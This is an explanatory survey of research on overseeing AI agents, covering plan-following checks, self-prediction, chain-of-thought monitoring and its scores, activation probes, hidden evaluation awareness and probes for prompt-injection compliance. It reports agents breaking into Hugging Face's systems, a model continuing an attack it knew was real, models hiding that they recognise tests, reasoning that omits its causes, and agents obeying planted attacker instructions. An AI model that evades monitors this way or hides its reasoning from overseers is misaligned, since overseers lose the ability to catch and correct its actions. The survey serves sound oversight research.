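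In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow a plan declared in advance. A language model wrote a plan for each task and passed it to a standard agent, which chose one action at a time in response to the latest result. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order. On three sets of tasks (household navigation, web browsing and software repair), agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task set. On a fourth set, also web browsing, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents followed long plans least often. In one pairing of model and tasks, they followed 73% of the shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

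An agent can depart from its stated plan without intending to deceive, because it writes the plan before seeing any results and then reacts to them. The plan may also lose influence as the transcript grows. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents worked under eight variations of a plan, and found that reminding an agent of its plan at intervals reduced violations. They also found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so an overseer shouldn't treat every departure as a fault.

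Most departures are probably harmless, such as a skipped check or two steps in reverse order, so "the agent left its plan" is a poor alarm. If 55% of runs depart from the plan and nearly all runs are harmless, the alarm's false-positive rate is about 55%. Its likelihood ratio is then at most about 1.8, even if every harmful run departs from its plan, which makes it weaker than the retailer's wording monitor. Checking runs against the plan can also miss harmful ones. The program that Oota and colleagues used ignored extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent could pass after completing the plan and also making an unapproved payment. A more useful alarm would sound when the agent pays an account or contacts an address that the plan doesn't mention.

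Overseers can also use software to enforce the plan. Oota and colleagues built programs that make the agent follow the structure of its declared plan, and task success rose from 48% to 92% in household navigation and from 36% to 44% in software repair. How well an enforced plan predicts the agent's actions depends on whether the agent can revise it. One of the programs carries out a fixed list of steps, so approving the list comes close to approving the actions. Another lets the agent rewrite the remaining steps after each result, so an overseer knows the procedure the agent will follow but not which actions it will take.

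### Asking a model what it would do

A model's answer to "what would you do?" might be informative because the same network will later choose the action, and it could have information about its own tendencies that no outsider has. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations, including ones on demographic bias, lying under pressure and violations of company policy. They tested 12 models from six labs, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two.

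Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each condition. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions don't track the differences between conditions and 1 means they track them perfectly.

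| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its own answer, given its measured record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Its own answer, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
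| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with correlations of +0.35 and +0.24 respectively. Part of this lead may come from averaging the other models' answers, which cancels out individual errors. But single models' answers also showed almost no self-knowledge, correlating at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked as well as asking it about itself (+0.28 against +0.24, a difference within the margin of error).

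Blandfort and Pawar estimate that most of the measurable variation in the tests of policy violations is specific to the model, so there was something particular to each model to know. There was little of this kind to know in the tests of capability, because models find the same subjects hard.

The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. For these, models that worked from a description predicted a rate for themselves that was 0.15 lower, on average, than for AI agents in general. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted for every subject that it would give in 0% of the time. An answer that is the same in every case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't change any decision. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that overseers should not take "I would not" as reassurance.

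Models may learn to describe themselves from text about AI assistants, and nothing in training may reward them for tracking their own tendencies. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its self-descriptions only narrowly. It also changed the behaviour, so the descriptions were partly out of date.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer and had to guess how the first model would answer a similar question in which at most two facts differed. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

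(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

That figure is an average, and some explanations made prediction worse. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Gains were smallest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6%, and largest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%.

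The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they tested different kinds of prediction. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment had seen the model decide a nearly identical case and give its reasons. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* had to forecast their own rates of behaviour across many situations. Someone's reasons for one decision can help to predict their next similar decision even if their general self-description is useless.

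Mayne and colleagues also found that most of the benefit isn't specific to the model. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and 88% to 95% of the gain remained. The model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also found a small advantage (+0.27 versus +0.25) but decline to treat it as such evidence. An overseer can largely ignore this disagreement, since both studies imply that a competent outsider with the same information would do about as well as the model itself.

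The best evidence for privileged knowledge comes from much narrower questions. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict details of their own behavior without writing out any reasoning, such as a particular word in their next response or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation would fit both results: the computation that produces a response may already contain the property being asked about, whereas no single computation represents a rate across many situations. If so, "which account are you about to pay?" is a better question for the refund agent than "do you ever pay the wrong account?" None of these studies tested this on an agent with a payment pending.

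Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could predict its own behavior wrongly, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that a single run can't settle whether an explanation was faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by calculating how accurate a predictor could be if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Randomness accounted for about a third of the shortfall from perfect accuracy in one model and about a seventh in another. The rest came from the explanations or from the predictors' use of them.

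### Why necessary reasoning should be visible

The chain of thought has an advantage over plans and self-predictions because the model may need it to do the task. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 argument by Scott Emmons and colleagues about when monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning. A model that can reach an answer without writing anything may settle on it internally and then write a plausible justification, from which a monitor learns little. If the model can't reach the answer without the text, the text can't be a mere justification, and a monitor should be able to follow the reasoning. Researchers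 had already shown that models often follow a hint planted in a question without mentioning it, but Emmons and colleagues pointed out that the models could have answered those questions without a chain of thought. In their own experiments, where the reasoning was necessary, monitors detected almost everything.

If the argument is right, monitoring works best against complicated harms. An agent needs many steps to break into a company's network, but it can pay a look-alike account without any reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of the dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Developers would need these tests before they could base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on reading the model's reasoning.

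Some practical evidence supports reading a model's written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This is the company's judgement of its own monitor, made after the event. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, calls the method promising but imperfect and warns that it may be fragile. For instance, training that penalises certain content in the reasoning can lead a model to leave that content out.

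### How researchers score monitorability

To compare models, researchers need a number. Melody Guan and colleagues proposed one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and others have adopted it. In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, the score is

true-positive rate × true-negative rate,

where the true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Researchers call it g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

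Suppose a monitor reads the refund agent's chain of thought and flags 80% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. Its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every refund scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0 × 1 = 0, even though it would be right 99% of the time if 1% of refunds were wrong. A monitor that flags refunds by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The score gives both error rates equal weight, so monitors with the same score can lead to very different losses. Here are the losses per 10,000 refunds from blocking every refund each monitor flags, again assuming that a wrong refund costs $100 and a mistaken block costs $5.

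| | Quiet monitor | Eager monitor |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 95% |
| True-negative rate | 95% | 80% |
| Monitorability score | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 16 | 4.75 |
| Total loss if 1% of refunds are wrong | $4,475 | $10,400 |
| Total loss if 10% are wrong | $22,250 | $14,000 |

When 1% of refunds are wrong, the eager monitor is worse than having no monitor, which would cost $10,000, but when 10% are wrong, it is by far the better of the two. An overseer who has only the score can't tell which case applies and needs the two rates separately.

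The calculation gets harder when the question is why a model gave an answer. If someone plants a hint in a question and the model gives the hinted answer, it may have followed the hint or reached that answer anyway, and a single response doesn't show which. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes Guan and colleagues' solution, which is to compare responses with and without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% of the time without it. Then the hint accounts for at least (60 − 15)/60 = 75% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers as influenced, its true-positive rate counts as 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

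Researchers measure the true-negative rate both without the hint and in responses where the model saw the hint but gave a different answer. This prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging every response where a hint was present. With true-negative rates of 95% and 90%, the score is 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.74.

This method favors the monitor because it assumes that as many flags as possible fall on answers that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives the full range of possible detection rates. If the hint caused exactly 75% of the hinted answers and the monitor flagged 60% of the hinted answers, the monitor could have caught anywhere from 47% to 80% of the answers that the hint caused.

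Sampling noise can also distort the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the score to compare the model Beam with a competitor, and describes a precaution that Guan and colleagues introduced. They use one set of responses to select the questions on which the hint has an effect, and a fresh set to calculate the score. Reusing the first set would favour questions where the effect was large by chance.

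### Necessary reasoning that leaves out a cause

Bürger and colleagues used part of this method to test the necessity argument. They gave models difficult classification tasks, which included diagnosing one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, choosing among 48 illnesses, and working out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and measured how much less often the model gave the correct answer. The drop gave them a minimum for the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. Another model judged whether each chain of thought used the fact in its reasoning or merely repeated it.

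To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they also forced the model to answer immediately. They kept only cases in which its probability of answering correctly was then below 1%, so the text couldn't be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

The monitoring still failed. In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from the model Qwen3-8B, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the chain of thought almost never gave either as a reason. Age and sex had similar unstated effects in the task with 48 illnesses.

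Bürger and colleagues also tested a possible defence of the necessity argument, that the model needed the text for other parts of the diagnosis and took the patient's sex into account separately at the end. They took reasoning that the model had produced without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the effect must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which the fact had shifted without leaving a visible trace.

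They conclude that "necessary" is too coarse a category, because a model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer without needing to use any particular part of it on the factor a monitor is looking for. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to that factor, and think Emmons and colleagues' successful experiments were probably of this kind. On this view, a monitor has a good chance of catching an agent that has to work out how to get past a security system, but a poor chance of noticing that the refund agent's preference for closing tickets slightly favoured the first matching account at every step.

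The experiments covered only benign behaviour, such as relying on a patient's sex in a diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much written reasoning dangerous behaviour requires. They also tested relatively small models, the largest with 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their scoring method would also give full marks to a model that claimed to rely on every fact.

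The failures also concern the reasons for an answer, which an overseer often doesn't need. A chain of thought that ends with a decision to send $400 to a certain account is good evidence that the model will make the payment, even if it omits what led to the decision. The overseer does need the reason when the action looks innocent without it. For example, a wrong answer on a test of dangerous capabilities is alarming only if the model gave it deliberately.

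### The reported decline with GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that keeping reasoning monitorable is a core research goal. But it stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

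OpenAI argues partly that Astra's better conduct makes up for its reasoning being harder to monitor. It reports, for example, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended on reading the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could explain part of the drop.

Critics are more worried about where the trend leads. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its present job. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of "looped transformers", a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. The experts mainly feared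 that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The necessity argument gives the critics some support. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's description of the set of tasks that Astra can complete without a chain of thought as "greatly expanded", and the argument gives no assurance about those tasks. They add that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their newest models, although Google DeepMind says the reasoning of its model, Gemini 4 Argon, remains legible and informative.

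Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements, so that outsiders can follow the trend. One of these is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions. All three companies publish some version of this comparison, but they use different tasks and metrics, so nobody can yet say whose models' reasoning is most useful to an overseer. Davies and Bearman also doubt that bad publicity is enough to protect monitorability, since OpenAI reported the decline and released Astra anyway.

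## Activations that predict an action before it is taken

OpenAI concluded that developers need audits that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. Such audits could examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token has its own list of numbers (2,560 in the small model Qwen3.5-4B). The model uses these lists to compute the next token, so they may contain signs of an upcoming action before it appears in the text.

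Activation probes look for signs of an upcoming action in a model's internal activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information a network's layers contain, and researchers later adapted it for safety monitoring. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it needs little enough extra compute to serve as a first screen.

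### How to build a probe

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, built probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They worked in four steps:

1. Run the model on many requests and label each one by what the model did: called a tool or didn't.
2. Pick a fixed point before the action, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and record one layer's activations there for every request. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so researchers can record them from a finished transcript without leaking the ending.
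3. Fit a linear classifier to the recordings. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
4. Test the classifier on requests that it wasn't trained on.

If x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probability of a tool call is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

A total of 0 inside the brackets gives a probability of 50%, and −1.66 gives 16%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

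Esakkiraja and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of nine transcript positions in each layer they sampled. With so many probes, some will do well by luck, so picking the best one by its test score exaggerates how good it is. Mendi and Bent (2026) avoid this in *Why2Speak* by choosing the layer using only the training data.

### Tool calls that are predictable before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks that sometimes require a tool call and sometimes don't. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The scores fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

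The decision indicated by the early probe matched the one indicated at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The models therefore usually kept their initial decision, though the reasoning may have changed it in some cases.

The researchers used steering to test whether the signal influences the decision. They subtracted the model's average activations on requests without a tool call from its average activations on requests with one. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations to encourage a call, or subtracted it to discourage one. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting.

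| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size changed no decisions, so disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. In one case, a user asked for "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, and the probe had estimated a 16% chance of a tool call. Under steering, the model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The model often invented justifications when steering induced a call. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 such cases, and in 53 of them the model had made up facts, values or user wishes to support the call.

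The steering results show that the direction can influence the model's decision. The researchers took the direction from a point before the model began to reason, but they applied it while the model read the request and throughout its response. The influence may therefore have come during the reasoning, so the results don't show that the model had already decided before it began to reason.

### A decision that appears late

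Mendi and Bent studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak up, for example when someone gets a fact wrong. Before the model, Qwen3-8B, began reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's score stayed about the same until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 by the end.

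The choice of model probably doesn't explain the contrast with the tool-call result. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, without reasoning, and a probe at the same early point in that version scored 0.997. Nearly the same network can therefore reach its decision on the same task early or late, depending on its training and whether it reasons first.

The task is a more likely explanation. In the tool benchmarks, the request and the list of available tools often make it clear whether to call a tool. In some cases the list is empty, so the model hardly needs to reason to see that it can't call one. Deciding whether to interrupt a conversation is harder. When Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning, it spoke up in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Because its initial leaning was almost always to speak, that leaning couldn't predict when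 it would end up staying silent.

The two studies also used different controls. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main analysis doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the text, so some of the probes' high scores may reflect how easy the outcome is to guess from the request. Mendi and Bent found that clues in the text could inflate their early scores. Many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background conversation, while the moments for speaking came from specially written scenarios, so a probe could score well by telling the two kinds of conversation apart. The researchers removed most of this advantage by testing within one type of scenario at a time.

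*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) gives another reason to compare probes with predictions made from the text. He and Jiralerspong trained networks to forecast a model's average activations during its answer from its activations while reading the prompt. The forecasts retained some information about behaviours such as deception. But activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. Much of what is predictable about an answer must therefore come from the prompt, which any competent reader could use.

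Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition. Its average accuracy was highest before the reasoning, at 51% (guessing would give 20%), and fell to 34% by the end of it. The model seems to identify the kind of situation early and choose its response later, so an overseer could easily mistake the early signal for a decision.

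These results suggest that overseers could predict early that the refund agent will pay the only account on file. If the agent has to compare two customers' order histories to choose an account, its choice would probably become predictable only near the end of its reasoning. Nobody has tested this on such an agent.

### The next word or the final choice

A probe can also score well because the model is about to write the answer, even if the model hasn't settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates. They recorded Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one and went on to answer correctly. They used one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

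The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, barely better than the 18.6% expected by chance. When the researchers planted an artificial signal of the final answer in the activations, the second probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. The probe was therefore sensitive enough for that kind of signal, but the model might represent its final answer in some other form.

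Another experiment had the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with extended reasoning, its final answer was much easier to read from its activations than the next candidate it would mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and type of probe together, so they can't say which change caused the reversal.

Their first result may explain the dip in Esakkiraja and colleagues' scores. Early in the reasoning, the activations may mostly carry what the model needs for its next few words, and those words could be about an option it will reject. For the same reason, a high score just before a tool call may show only that the model is about to write the call. That can be enough to block the call, but it gives the overseer almost no lead time.

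### Readable signals that the model doesn't use

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe has found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that a probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Even if the activations encode the property itself, later layers may not use it.

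In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write a rhyming second line. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. The models appeared to have planned the rhyme before starting the line.

The researchers then used activation patching to find out whether the models were using this information:

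1. Run the model on the line ending in "fright".
2. Run it again on the same line ending in "fear", and save the activations at one token and layer.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations at that token and layer with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the second line now rhymes with "fear".

If patching the activations at one position changes the rhyme, the information there affects what the model writes. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer produced the substituted rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models still relied on the rhyme word at the end of the first line, and patching that word changed the rhyme. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

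*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by removing information. It starts with a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true or false, breaks the probe down into simpler features of the activations, and switches off different sets of them. Switching off features that matter to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that matter only to the probe and 1% for random features. Inspecting the probe's weights wasn't enough to tell these sets apart.

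An overseer who only wants a forecast can use a signal that the model doesn't use, as long as the signal continues to accompany the action. It may stop doing so when conditions change. For example, a probe that has learned that a certain style of request usually precedes a payment will fail when customers start writing differently, even if the agent still chooses payments in the same way. Causal tests help an overseer judge how likely such a failure is.

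### Knowing and doing

Even a probe that accurately detects what a model has recognised may not predict what the model will do. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared when four models needed a tool with when they used one. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question if it failed at least once. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions.

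The models made unnecessary calls or left out necessary ones on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls in 38.2% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B left out necessary calls in 39.0%.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both were often accurate, though necessity was harder to predict on factual questions. But in the last layers at the final token, where the model selects its next word, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, so moving the activations along one probe's direction would hardly change the other's score. In most of the mismatches they traced, the necessity probe was right and the model acted against its prediction.

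Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong. Long calculations are harder than short ones, so a probe could predict necessity by detecting a calculation's length, even if the model had no estimate of its own ability. This would also explain why the probe did worse on factual questions, whose wording reveals less about their difficulty.

When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to follow the necessity probe, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a gentler method that uses a probe's prediction to write a short opening sentence guiding the model towards a tool call or a direct answer.

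Overseers should train the probe on what they need to predict. A probe that detects whether the refund agent has registered a mismatch between two accounts doesn't show whether the agent will stop. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but continued the attack.

### Probes in unfamiliar conditions

An overseer usually trains a probe on one set of cases and relies on it in another. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on three-line summaries of conversations did little better than chance on full conversations, even though the model and the decision were the same. New probes trained on full conversations worked, so the activations contained the information in a form that the old probe couldn't use.

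In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test involving evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and models don't always mention that they have recognised one. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

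When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, researchers can't easily tell whether the model recognised it, so they have no labels against which to check a probe. Donnelly and colleagues created labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, while leaving any mention of the test out of its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers by default, 94% when the instructions described the session as an evaluation, and none when they said it wasn't one.

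They then built ten probes on the original model, which had never learned to use the symbol, and tested whether the probes could predict the symbol's use. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began to reason. Four other probes used directions that separate prompts about testing from prompts about ordinary use, three of them taken from earlier work. These four probes had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

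Even 0.661 overstates how well the probes did, because it is the best result from ten probes at several positions. It is the median of four scores: 0.794, 0.850, 0.512 and 0.527. The 0.850 came from a benchmark in which every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Two other ways of reading activations did about as well as the best probe, with top medians of 0.717 and 0.632.

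On a set of prompts designed to suggest a test, one of the established directions had an AUROC of 0.443, slightly worse than chance. Yet pushing the activations along it raised the symbol's frequency from 4.8% to 45.7%, and pushing them the other way eliminated the symbol. This is the opposite of the failure with the rhymes. Successful steering doesn't show that a probe can give advance warning, because a direction may strongly influence behaviour when someone pushes on it but reveal little about what the model will do when left alone.

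The study covers one model and one training method. The symbol also correlated more strongly with the format of test questions than with signs that a user was probing the model's intentions, so it is an imperfect label for evaluation awareness. The extra training may have changed the activations enough to make the original model's probes outdated. Developers keep retraining the models they deploy, so an overseer would face the same problem and need to recheck a probe after each update.

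The predictors that He and Jiralerspong trained on up to 500,000 prompts transferred better, working on two new collections of prompts as well. But they predicted the average activations of whole answers, which are easier to predict than an unspoken belief about being tested.

### From a tool call to harmful intent

Decisions to call a tool are usually harmless. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 20,000 support requests, half of which end in a refund, and 100 of those refunds go to the wrong person. A perfect probe for payment calls would flag all 10,000 refunds. An alarm would raise the probability of a wrong refund only from 0.5% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is as weak as the wording monitor's. Without an alarm, a wrong refund would be impossible, because the agent would not be making a payment. The overseer could use such a probe to choose which requests to check more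 closely, but not which payments to block.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes separate probes for whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next call is likely to be. The risk estimate is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it can mislead if the probe detects a dangerous situation instead of a dangerous choice.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows how this happens with agents that read instructions planted by an attacker. The usual method is to train a probe to separate runs in which the agent obeys the attacker from all other runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe perfectly separated runs that contained an attack from runs that didn't, even though the agent had behaved safely in both groups. It was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.672. An overseer who saw only a combined score could have mistaken the probe for a good predictor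 of unsafe actions.

Sinha then trained probes only on runs that contained an attack, so that they couldn't score well just by detecting one. The same type of classifier improved to 0.763, and a better one reached 0.853, using activations from before the agent made the unsafe call. But a classifier that saw only the text in the agent's context scored 0.855. When the training and test data shared no user tasks, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. The activations had a clearer advantage in detecting that an attack was present, and they may also help when an overseer can't see the full text.

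Sinha suggests that training on the wrong comparison may explain some of the field's conflicting results. Fomin and colleagues, whose work Sinha cites, found a direction that perfectly separated their constructed examples but missed 342 test cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha didn't rerun their data, so this explanation is untested.

Even the retrained probes predict only that an agent will make a call that serves the attacker, not that it intends harm. The agent may make that call because it has mistaken the attacker's instructions for its user's. The prediction may still be enough to justify blocking the call.

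## Warning signs during a task and the time they leave

An overseer can block a call only if the alarm comes before the call. Error rates alone don't show when the alarm comes. A monitor that catches 80% of wrong refunds a minute after the money is sent has the same true-positive rate as one that catches 80% of them an hour earlier.

### Onset, harm and lead time

Suppose the retailer's agent starts clearing a backlog of refund requests at 9:00. At 9:40 it merges the records of two customers with nearly the same name. At 10:10 it sends the refunds, and $400 goes to the wrong person. At 10:30 it finishes and reports success. The onset of the failure is the merge and the harm is the payment, so an alarm's lead time depends on which of the two it is measured to.

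| Time of alarm | What the monitor has done | Lead on the merge | Lead on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:28 | Warned before the failure began | 12 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 9:50 | Detected a failure under way | None (10 minutes late) | 20 minutes |
| 10:30 | Classified a finished run | None (50 minutes late) | None (20 minutes late) |

Three monitors that raised these alarms on every failed run and on no successful one would each have a perfect AUROC. Only the two earlier alarms could stop the payment. The 9:50 alarm is too late to prevent the merge, but detection can be enough when the harm comes well after the onset.

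The onset is often harder to find than in this example. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correction could have made a failed run succeed. They planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. For runs that had failed on their own, they had language models propose the decisive step and check each other's proposals. They then trained a small monitor on pairs of transcripts that differed by one step. It learned to let the run continue if the transcript stopped just before the error, and to raise an alarm if it included the error.

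A monitor trained this way detects the error as it happens, although Zhang and colleagues call this early failure prediction. In the refund example, its ideal alarm would come at 9:40, at the moment of the merge and 30 minutes before the payment.

### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, developed a protocol called PREWARN to measure whether a monitor warns of a failure or only detects it. It works for any failure whose onset someone has marked, and it has three steps:

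1. Cap false alarms, as Gao does, at a rate such as 5% of healthy responses, and set the threshold on one set of responses.
2. Run the monitor with that threshold on new responses and record where it raises its first alarm in each.
3. Compare the first alarms with the onsets. The main results are the share of failures that raise any alarm, the share of those alarms that come before the onset, and the median distance between alarm and onset.

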